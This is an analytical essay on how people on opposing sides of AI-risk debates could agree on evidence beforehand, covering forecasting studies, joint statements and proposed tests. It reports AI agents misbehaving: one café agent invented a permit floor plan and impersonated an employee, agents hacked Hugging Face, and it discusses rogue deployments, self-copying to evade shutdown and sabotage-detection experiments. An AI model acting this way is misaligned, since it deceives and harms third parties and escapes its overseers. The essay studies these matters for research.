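Most of these changes of mind are about when AI will reach some level of ability, and so about how resources translate into skill. Patel and Erdil disagree about how far AI can improve itself with available computing power, so evidence about the power AI would bring might not affect their disagreement. Both could move their dates forward by ten years without changing their view of what a highly capable system could do in the world.

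The proofs bear on returns to intelligence in one respect, because they show that more ability or effort than people had applied to mathematics could achieve much more. Ability and effort are hard to separate. Patel attributes AI's successes to "incredible persistence" as well as an unusual capacity to connect ideas from different fields. If the successes came mostly from persistence, the proofs are evidence about the quantity of thinking, which the definition of returns holds equal. Giving AI systems of different ability the same computing budget for the same open problems would help separate the effects of ability and effort.

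The link between an AI's skill and its power in the world is still largely untested. Patel notes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't work as a video editor. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* made a similar point about institutions, warning that even very fast progress inside AI companies could take far longer to change daily life. Aaronson hopes that the upheaval will "merely" affect people who work on hard mathematical problems, which leaves open whether it will spread.

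Even a great proof can give people little power, as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would. Much online security relies on the difficulty of finding the two large primes that someone multiplied to make a key. A proof would give a better estimate of how many primes lie below a given number, but that wouldn't reveal which two they used, as MoveTheNeedle.news explains.

A fast method for finding those primes, by contrast, would let its holder read messages and forge signatures that depend on such keys. Aaronson expects some of the coming algorithms to break encryption now in use. He is virtually certain that AI companies already have at least one major unpublished result in the area, though he is much less sure what it is. Such a result would turn mathematical skill into power quite directly. The company holding it would have that power at first, but the power would shrink as others replaced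 the broken systems.

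## Three attempts to agree on evidence in advance

In 2026, Aaronson complained that people kept changing what would count as a real test of AI. Such complaints are easier to judge if both sides commit themselves beforehand. Since 2023, three projects have tried to get people with opposing views to do that, either by forecasting results or by naming the evidence that would change their minds.

### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

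In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. Months of discussion changed neither group's forecast much. Critics said the two groups had hardly engaged with each other, so in April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) calls the method adversarial collaboration because opponents work together to find out what divides them.

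They chose 22 people who disagreed strongly. The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The eleven proponents, labeled "concerned" in the study, were AI safety researchers and generalists expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of them.

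The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median proponent spent 31. The two groups argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where each person had to summarize the other's view. The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Skeptics | Proponents |
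|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six proponents lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which had come out in March. The skeptics' estimates barely changed as a group, with the median rising slightly and the mean falling. The most worried skeptic and the least worried proponent ended with similar estimates, 2% and 2.4%.

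Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason the two sides still disagreed. By the end, each could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the people who held them. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' version of the proponents' case left out the first argument on the proponents' own list, that survival requires many things to go right.

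### Putting a number on a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on the main dispute. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 candidates. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and four that took about an hour. All but one concerned events by 2030.

For each question, a participant gave the probability, c, that the event would happen, and their estimate of catastrophe if it did, p₁. Together with their current estimate, p, this fixes the estimate they should hold if the event does not happen, p₀, because the two possible estimates have to average out to the present one:

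p = c·p₁ + (1 − c)·p₀

The value of information is how far the person expects the answer to move them. The following formula reproduces the figures that Rosenberg and colleagues published:

value = c·D(p₁, p) + (1 − c)·D(p₀, p)

D(a, p) = a log(a/p) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − p))

D measures the distance between a new estimate, a, and the old one, using base-10 logarithms. Logarithms give a move from 0.1% to 0.2% more weight than percentage points would, which matters when half the participants' estimates are near zero.

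In the study's example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. If AI does this, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Learning the answer to this question is worth 0.0045 to her, while learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217, so the question gives her about 2% of the most she could learn. That would have made it one of the proponents' better cruxes.

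Among questions about events by 2030, the best one for the median skeptic was worth 1.15% of the maximum, and the best one for the median proponent was worth 2.43%. When each person could pick their favorite from the list, the medians were 9.5% for skeptics and 5.3% for proponents.

Evidence could still change these people's minds despite the low scores. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising above 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%. Such a person considers anything that would alarm them very unlikely, and the formula gives it a lower score for that reason. The formula works well for finding questions people expect to learn from, but poorly for finding evidence that would shock them.

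### The questions that mattered, and to whom

The table gives group medians for some of the questions. For comparison, the median estimates of catastrophe before any of these events were 25% for proponents and 0.10% for skeptics.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, proponents | Chance, skeptics | Risk if it happens, proponents | Risk if it happens, skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
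| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 26% | 0.20% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
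| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.10% |

For each group, the most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median skeptic would learn nothing from AI safety researchers changing theirs. One skeptic said of these researchers that "if they don't convince me now", their later views might not matter either. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly took a change of mind among their peers as a sign that new evidence had appeared. That is reasonable, but it doesn't specify what the evidence would be.

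The question about METR did the most to bring the two sides together. In 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one proponent, some version of it was the best question available. The study follows one typical pair, under the aliases Blake, a skeptic at 0.2%, and Yael, a proponent at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, so their gap would grow. If METR did not find them by the end of 2030, which both think is more likely, Yael would drop to 19.4%. When the two results are weighted by their probability, the pair's gap of 22.7 percentage points is expected to shrink by about one point, or 5.35% on the study's logarithmic scale.

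So most of the expected agreement comes from proponents lowering their estimates if nothing happens. A positive finding would raise the skeptics' median tenfold, but they gave it a 1% chance. If they accepted the proponents' figure of 25% instead, their overall estimate would be roughly 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.1%, or 0.33%. That is about three times their original estimate but still far below 25%, which supports the study's conclusion that expectations about 2030 explain little of the disagreement.

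Economic growth was a poor crux. The question about 4% growth had no value for the median person in either group, even though people on both sides often argue from growth and skeptics still cite ordinary growth as a sign that AI's effects are modest. Some participants saw no clear connection between growth and risk, and others pointed out that the United States had 4% growth in the late 1990s.

The study's proponents gave a median chance of 43% that the world economy would grow by at least 15% in some year by 2070. The skeptics' median was 2%, and their highest estimate was below the lowest proponent's. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI and others as a sign that people had managed to keep powerful AI under control, so each side could cite it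 as evidence for its own view.

Some promising questions also failed because of their wording. Both groups cared whether AI systems tend to seek power and resources whatever their goals. But the median participant in each group placed no value on a question about four peer-reviewed papers demonstrating this. One proponent thought such papers would be too easy to produce, and another said everything depended on who judged them.

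### How the early forecasts turned out

Most of the questions run until 2030, but the one about mathematics is effectively settled. That question was whether AI would supply the key pieces of a solution to one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems, one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, or the Collatz conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem, and AI helped prove it in November 2026, more than three years before the deadline.

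The skeptics had considered this twice as likely as the proponents had. Neither group expected it to change their estimates of catastrophe much. The proponents' median estimate was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't, so if anything they expected a solution to reassure them slightly. The skeptics' median was 0.12% if AI solved one and 0.10% if it didn't. Anyone who now treats the proofs as decisive evidence for either side disagrees with what both groups said in 2023.

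They may have mispredicted their own reactions, however. They had ten minutes for the question, and they were picturing one solved problem rather than hundreds of results in a few months. Participants also made this mistake elsewhere in the study. Proponents often said that particular AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several later lowered their estimates because governments were paying attention. On another question, about AI causing two escalating disasters, the proponents' median estimate of catastrophe was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour's.

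The experts were closer than the superforecasters on an older forecast. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Models reached that standard in July 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did.

The two questions, both about mathematics, show that a person's short-term forecasts are a poor guide to which camp they belong to. In the 2022 tournament, too, the groups often agreed about the next few years but differed widely on extinction. Two questions on one subject aren't enough to show which camp forecasts AI better.

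### What still divided them

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to different expectations about how long AI will take to far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would stay difficult even for advanced AI, and how well society will respond to the dangers.

Some of these involve returns to intelligence, and answers to two other questions make that clearer. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among skeptics and 88% among proponents. But the median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among proponents and 2450 among skeptics. Three skeptics said it would never happen.

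The skeptics therefore accepted that AI would become very capable but expected it to gain power only centuries later, if at all. They argued that the last 5% of tasks might be important ones that still need people. Robots might lag behind software, and an AI system without physical abilities would struggle to control resources. People might also choose not to use the technology widely, which the median skeptic gave a 20% chance and the median proponent 4%. These doubts all concern the step from skill to power, and evidence from games and theorems has little bearing on that step.

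The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period and for a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being. Proponents put the chance of at least one such outcome in the next thousand years at 40%, and skeptics put it at 30%. Proponents expected nearly all of the danger before 2100, while skeptics placed most of it later.

The two groups' different defaults underlay these disagreements. A proponent called Teshi in the study said that skeptics listed the steps extinction requires and multiplied their probabilities, while proponents did the same with the steps survival requires. The choice of list can determine the answer. With five independent events that each have a 50% chance, the probability of extinction is about 3% if extinction requires all five and about 97% if survival does.

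Skeptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments in general. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that proponents rely on such arguments because they are predicting a break with history and so can't rely on precedent. Another replied that this doesn't make the arguments any more reliable, and that proponents should worry if they can't persuade people with good forecasting records. The reply has some merit, although those records come mostly from questions that resolve within a year or two.

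### Two days without a disagreement

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, hosted a workshop that included Thomas Larsen, who had helped write *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, who had helped write *AI as Normal Technology*. These were that year's two best-known accounts of AI's future. Larsen, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

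Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which Larsen, Kapoor, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Arvind Narayanan revised until all of them accepted it. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, from November 2025, lists eleven points of agreement. Five are about what will happen:

- Until strong AGI exists, AI will behave like a normal technology. Automating part of AI research will speed up the whole, but not dramatically, because the remaining parts will hold it back.
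- Strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade.
- AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, possibly by 2027 or 2028.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably by the end of that year.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

The other six mostly concern policy. The authors agree that nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, and that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They want developers to be more open and accept independent audits, and governments to build technical expertise. They think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. They also agree that rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous.

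This much agreement is useful to policymakers, but it makes the events of the next few years weaker evidence about who is right. In 2026, Kapoor and colleagues reported that models had started to reach the top of most major benchmarks. Both sides had predicted this, so it favored neither.

"We all expect" can hide differences in confidence, though. Suppose a proponent is 60% sure that something won't happen and a skeptic is 95% sure. Both can sign a statement that they don't expect it. If it happens anyway, the proponent had given it a 40% chance and the skeptic 5%, a likelihood ratio of 8 in the proponent's favor. Asterisk suggests a gap like this when it says that the *AI 2027* authors agree "only barely" that strong AGI will probably not come before 2029. Their median dates were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. The statement would have been a much better test if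 everyone had written a percentage beside each point.

### Did AI discover new science early?

One of the shared expectations soon came into doubt. The six authors wrote that in early 2029 the world would probably look much as it did in 2025, and that AI systems would "not be able to independently discover new science". Within about a year, AI had settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

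Whether this counts depends on what "independently" and "science" mean, and the authors defined neither. AI came up with the main ideas for minimum spanning trees independently, but people chose the problem and checked the answer. If science has to include choosing a question, running experiments and judging what they show, then the agents' failure at open-ended AI research in the summer of 2026 is better evidence, and it fits the original expectation.

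Still, most readers in 2025 would probably have counted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as new science, and on that reading the expectation failed more than two years early. The failure counts against both sides, but probably more against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected slower progress. They can fairly reply that their argument was about feedback from the real world, which a proof doesn't need.

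The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. When it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, its forecasters' median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November, their dates were two to four years later. A year later, the project's forecasts were much earlier again. Forecasters should revise their forecasts, but changes this large suggest that the dates depend heavily on the latest results.

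The statement does contain one real test, though it is slow. According to Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor will accept that their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful" if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the decade. The *AI 2027* team thinks it more likely than not that AI companies will automate AI research and reach superintelligence within that time. What happens by 2035 should therefore count against one side or the other.

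Even this test provides little evidence about returns to intelligence. Strong AGI, as defined in the statement, would already have overcome most of the obstacles that skeptics have in mind, so it is easy to agree that it would change the world. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and treat strong AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, and they don't think anyone can build it in a laboratory. For them, success in the open world is part of the definition. The authors disagree about whether ability measured in a laboratory leads to that success, and the shared definition doesn't address this disagreement.

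The six ended by promising to develop measures that could distinguish their two futures in advance, and said they were already working on them together.

### CRUX

Kapoor and Narayanan also lead CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). It has a similar aim, but it is not the joint set of measures that the statement promised. Kapoor and colleagues launched it in 2026 with 17 researchers from universities, government, companies and nonprofits. They include Helen Toner of CSET, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the philosopher Seth Lazar and staff of the UK AI Security Institute. They say their expectations about AI vary, but none of them wrote *AI 2027*. The launch essay thanks Kokotajlo for conversations that informed the project and Carlini for comments on the first task.

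The team looks for tasks for its open-world evaluations that would take a person days or weeks. It prefers to test abilities that are expensive or unreliable today but might soon be widespread, so that a result can serve as a warning. It planned a new experiment every month or two, on subjects from AI research and governance to physical work.

The launch essay gives no predictions from members about whether the first agent would publish an iPhone app, so it is hard to say whose expectations the result should have changed. The 2023 study included a much harder version of this test, in which five apps written entirely by AI would reach Apple's top ten and five AI-written review articles would appear in good journals. The median participant on each side said that even this would not change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

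The second experiment, on open-ended AI research, did better. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, who knew how the agents would work but not which research questions the agents would get. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the agents would find something of interest to the original researchers, and the agents did. For instance, one agent found that training a model on the style of harmful answers, without the harmful content, did not make it misbehave more broadly.

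Two-thirds of the survey's respondents also said in advance that the software running the agents might explain a failure. When the agents failed, the team tested that explanation with the repeat run in OpenAI's software and found little support for it. In the dispute over AI risk, it is rare for one person to give a reason for discounting a result and for another to check it within weeks.

The respondents had little confidence in their forecasts, which varied widely. Even with the full record, they disagreed about why the agents had failed. Some blamed a lack of creativity, and others thought the agents had become locked into an early belief. The cause matters for future progress because a lack of creativity might be harder to fix than a tendency to stick with early beliefs.

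Kirgis and colleagues say evaluations like theirs are most persuasive when people with different views carry them out. Kapoor and Narayanan are skeptics, so an experiment in which Kokotajlo or Lifland chose half the tasks would be harder for proponents to dismiss.

### What each attempt pinned down

People can learn from a result only if they said beforehand how likely they thought it was and what it would mean, and if it arrives while they still remember what they said.

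| | 2023 study | 2025 statement | CRUX's research experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading figures from both camps took part as equals | No, participants were anonymous | Yes | No |
| Participants gave probabilities for results | Yes | Only median dates for strong AGI | Yes |
| They said how a result would change their wider view | Yes | Only for strong AGI | No |
| Results came within a few months | No | No | Yes |

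Participants in the 2023 study worked out how dozens of possible events would affect their views of AI risk, but had to wait years to learn whether most of them would happen. CRUX's collaborators got their answer quickly, but nobody had asked them beforehand how an acceptance or a rejection would affect their views. Kirgis and colleagues admit that their results may not clarify how fast AI research will speed up, because the fastest route might not depend on open-ended work at all. A proponent who believes this could have said before the experiment that they would give its result little weight.

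None of the three measured returns to intelligence directly. The questions in the 2023 study were about catastrophe, which also depends on AI systems' goals and how people respond. Someone could expect enormous returns and still think catastrophe unlikely because they expect AI to be friendly. The 2025 statement included success in its definition of strong AGI. CRUX tests what an agent can do, but measuring returns would require comparing agents of different ability given the same resources.

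CRUX came closest to such a comparison almost by accident. In trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues gave the same two research questions to the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. The resulting papers were worse, and the agents skimmed the earlier research, wrote unintelligibly and stopped after a few days. With reasoning set very high, the reading and writing improved, but the agents still settled on weak ideas too early. This suggests that more reasoning did little for the choice of ideas, which mattered most. But the runs with more reasoning also used more computing power, and the original researchers never graded the trial papers.

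## What an observation would need for both sides to accept it

Each reason given in this dispute for discounting evidence points to something the evidence lacks, so an observation with none of these gaps would be hard for either side to dismiss.

| Discount | What the observation would need |
|---|---|
| Games and proofs are closed worlds | An open world with people who react |
| AI is not yet a real agent | A general agent that does the whole job without help |
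| Humans differ too little in ability | Systems of widely varying ability, including some above the human level |
| The winner had more copies, money or contacts | Equal money, computing power and access |
| Skill is not power | An outcome that measures control of resources |
| People with good tools would do as well | Human teams with tools, for comparison |
| Anyone can explain a result afterwards | Probabilities written down before the result |

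To vary ability, researchers first have to rank AI systems by it. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin relies most on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 40 benchmarks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection applies here, because different benchmarks could rank the systems differently. Comparing models released a year or two apart would avoid most of the problem, because the newer one is usually better at nearly everything.

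Resources are hard to hold equal because more capable models tend to be larger and cost more to run. Wiblin repeats a rumor that Anthropic's Claude Mythos is about five times the size of the models before it. On the same budget, such a model can take fewer steps than a cheaper one. Equal budgets are probably still the fairest rule, since money can buy most other resources.

Comparing AI with people has the same problem here as in forecasting, because people who are always allowed to use the best AI can hardly do worse than it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest testing people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI under fixed rules. If AI alone did as well as people working with AI, the people would no longer be adding anything, even though they had never done worse than the AI.

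The observation has to measure control of resources rather than skill, because a forecast can be right about what AI will be able to do and wrong about the effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published a detailed forecast of the next five years of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded.

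Proponents write down probabilities more readily than skeptics do. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) could check their own scenario because it contained numbers. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe the world of 2035 because they think such scenarios make sense only within the proponents' worldview. But a shared test would need only their probability for one result, not a scenario. They came close to giving one when they predicted that AI would not outperform people at forecasting.

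### What agreement on relevance would do

In the opening example, a win at a game left the proponent and the skeptic further apart because they disagreed about whether games transfer. Suppose they design a test together, and both give a probability of 0.9 that its results transfer to power in the real world. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability of success is

if returns are high: (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.86

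if returns are low: (0.9 × 0.09) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.131

The likelihood ratio is now about 6.6 for both of them.

| Belief in high returns | Proponent | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| After one success | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| After three independent successes | 0.999 | 0.97 |
| After one failure | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| After three independent failures | 0.02 | 0.0005 |

One success on the test narrows the gap between the two sides from 0.70 to 0.54, and three narrow it to 0.03. The two sides only have to agree beforehand on what the test would mean, even if they disagree about returns to intelligence.

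The successes have to come from different kinds of test. If the same test were run three times, either all three results would transfer or none would, so the possibility that they don't transfer could explain all three successes. Three successes would then move the skeptic's probability only to 0.85.

Agreement also means the proponent could lose a lot of confidence. In the opening example, a failure lowered the proponent's confidence from 0.80 to 0.47, and here it lowers it to 0.39. Anyone who wouldn't accept that drop shouldn't put transfer at 0.9.

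### Businesses run by AI systems of different ability

A business has customers, suppliers and rivals who react, and its bank balance is a simple measure of the resources it controls. The company Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. Wiblin described their progress in July 2026. The café's agent hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and impersonated an employee to seek an alcohol license. The café's balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.

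Wiblin says it would be "a really big update" if businesses run by AI agents became profitable and competed successfully with human managers. Their losses so far are weak evidence about returns to intelligence. Both sides expected losses like these, since proponents think the agents are not ready and skeptics think the open world is hard to operate in. Many new cafés run by people also fail. Each business also had only one agent, with no weaker agent, stronger agent or human manager for comparison.

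A better test would give AI systems of several levels of ability the same starting money, and give human teams the same amount. The two sides should then make these predictions:

| Ability of the system | Proponents should predict | Skeptics should predict |
|---|---|---|
| Well below human managers | Losses | Losses |
| About equal to human managers | Profits like those of the human teams | Profits like those of the human teams |
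| Well above human managers | Profits that keep rising with ability | Profits that level off near those of the human teams |

Only the last row separates them, and no current system clearly belongs in it. A test today would mostly provide a baseline for later tests.

Business results also vary a lot by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups' average returns, by the usual statistical standard, researchers need about

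n = 16 × (s / d)²

businesses in each group, where s is the standard deviation of returns. Suppose s is 50 percentage points a year. Detecting a 20-point difference takes 100 businesses per group, but detecting a 100-point difference takes only four. A proponent who expects enormous gains has therefore made a claim that is cheap to test. It would cost much more to confirm the skeptics' claim that profits level off, because a small gain is hard to tell from none.

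The choice of business could determine the result in advance. A café can serve only so many customers, so its profits would level off even if returns to intelligence were high. Letting each system choose any legal business would remove that limit.

Profits also depend on which tactics a system will use. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation of running a vending machine, some recent models have earned less because their developers trained them to behave more ethically. A proponent could therefore object that an unscrupulous agent could earn more than a law-abiding one, and nobody could responsibly test an unscrupulous agent on real customers. Customers and rivals also resist a system much less than people trying to shut it down would.

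### AI that speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project said its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor was over recursive self-improvement. It argued that the resulting systems would make the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe irrelevant.

The best evidence so far is the doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress that Patel cited, which comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR examined performance data, computing and staffing records and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The size of the acceleration is less certain, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending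 on the benchmark analysis. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's figures that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it used to. This fits the 80% figure, since 2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model assigned less than a 4% chance to an effect this large by November. The estimate is also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and it was the main reason they moved their forecasts forward. A result this unlikely under a model is a good reason to revise the model, but also a reason to double-check the measurement.

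Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in roughly these steps:

1. AI improves through better methods and through more computing power. If each normally contributes half and computing power keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.
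2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace rises with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times as much labor.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of labor has to keep rising.

Cotra roughly estimates that AI now has to make researchers about ten times as fast to double progress, which is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic employees informally report. A proponent can point to the tenfold speedup, which Anthropic probably could not have achieved by hiring, while a skeptic can point out that it only doubled progress. But the calculation assumes that experiments limit progress, so it isn't independent evidence that they do.

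Wiblin gives other reasons to expect such a limit. Anthropic's research team grew from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up its progress. An AI researcher also told him that some tasks that took a year during a doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, but that such improvements in tools had only kept the field's progress roughly constant. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

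Skeptics have a practical reason to withhold judgment, which is that they can't see most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If each side chose a researcher to read the full version under a confidentiality agreement, the two could at least report whether they interpreted it the same way.

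Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures of how far AI has automated AI research and with what effects. Several, such as the number of researchers, how they spend their time, and computing's share of research spending, would reveal little about a company's methods. Another measure is how much less computing power each year's models need to reach a fixed score. No single measure is enough, but if that computing requirement began to fall faster while the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments stayed the same, AI would be the most likely reason.

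Staff surveys are easier to run but provide much weaker evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) concluded that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. The tests in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* have a different weakness. According to Wiblin, Anthropic picked cases where the person had gone wrong, and Claude Mythos suggested a better research direction in 64% of them. Where the person thought they had chosen well, AI had a better idea only 20% of the time.

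Both sides agree that recursive self-improvement (RSI) would be evidence for the proponents. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong and write that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved", without saying how much more likely. They also argue that RSI would not lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. Proponents, by contrast, rest almost their whole argument on RSI.

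The two sides have not agreed on what would count as recursive self-improvement. In July 2026 Anthropic set itself a threshold. As Cotra summarizes it, progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that people still direct the research. A stricter definition would require progress to keep speeding up after people had stopped contributing.

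Even that would show only that AI can turn computation into skill faster than people can. It would not show whether the resulting system could gain or keep power against opposition, because nobody in an AI laboratory is trying to take its resources away.

### Gaining resources against opposition

An AI system that took resources and kept them while people tried to get them back would be direct evidence about power. Something partly like this happened in the second half of 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. METR investigated how the agents had behaved. Its *Progress Report* (2026) had already judged it plausible that agents inside the leading AI companies could start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge, and had a motive to do so. A rogue deployment is easier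 to start than to keep going once people notice it.

A single incident is hard to weigh. Human criminals also break into companies, so a successful attack does not show that the attacker was more intelligent than people. News reports leave out most of the attempts that failed, and nobody gave the attacker and the defenders equal resources.

The two sides could make an incident more informative by defining it beforehand. They might define it as an AI system keeping a specified amount of money or computing power for thirty days while a competent organization tries to recover it. Suppose they agree that the chance of this within two years is 0.6 if returns are high and 0.1 if they are low. An incident would have a likelihood ratio of 6 and raise the skeptic's probability that returns are high from 0.10 to 0.40. Two years without one would have a ratio of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and lower the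 proponent's probability only from 0.80 to 0.64. The forecasters in the 2023 study faced a similar asymmetry, because most of them expected nothing alarming to happen by 2030.

A controlled contest would be safer and more informative than waiting for an incident. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers tell an AI system to sabotage research in an isolated copy of a company's network, then count how often the company's safeguards catch it. Researchers could adapt this by having systems of different ability, and teams of human hackers, try to seize and hold computing power against the same defenders on the same budget. Chan and colleagues warn that isolation makes such tests less realistic, and that they don't show whether a system would misbehave without instructions. The second limitation matters a lot for risk, but it matters little for returns because they concern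 what a system can do if it tries.

| Requirement | Businesses at several levels of ability | Faster AI research at Anthropic | A real incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open world with people who react | Yes | Partly, since nobody opposes the system | Yes |
| General agent without help | Yes, if nobody intervenes | No, people direct the work | Depends on the incident |
| Wide range of ability | Yes, once superhuman systems exist | Partly, across successive models | No |
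| Equal resources | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome is control of resources | Partly, as profit | No | Yes |
| Human teams with tools | Yes | Only as the earlier pace of research | No |
| Probabilities written beforehand | Possible | Partly, in forecasts from August | Possible |

The business test meets the most requirements, but only on paper, because its decisive comparison needs systems that are well above human managers.

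### Evidence that comes too late

Proponents have a serious objection to waiting for any of these results. Researchers can safely experiment only with systems that people can contain, and both sides already agree that such systems have limited power. A system powerful enough to settle the question might also be too powerful to contain, in which case people would learn the answer too late to act on it.

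In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, from the moment when AI is visibly in charge. If the point of no return comes much earlier, everyone could still be arguing about ambiguous evidence when it passes. Mowshowitz thinks the point of no return is unlikely to come in 2027, but that it realistically could.

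Ordinary delays make the problem worse. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months later. AI time horizons roughly double in that time, at the rate METR has measured.

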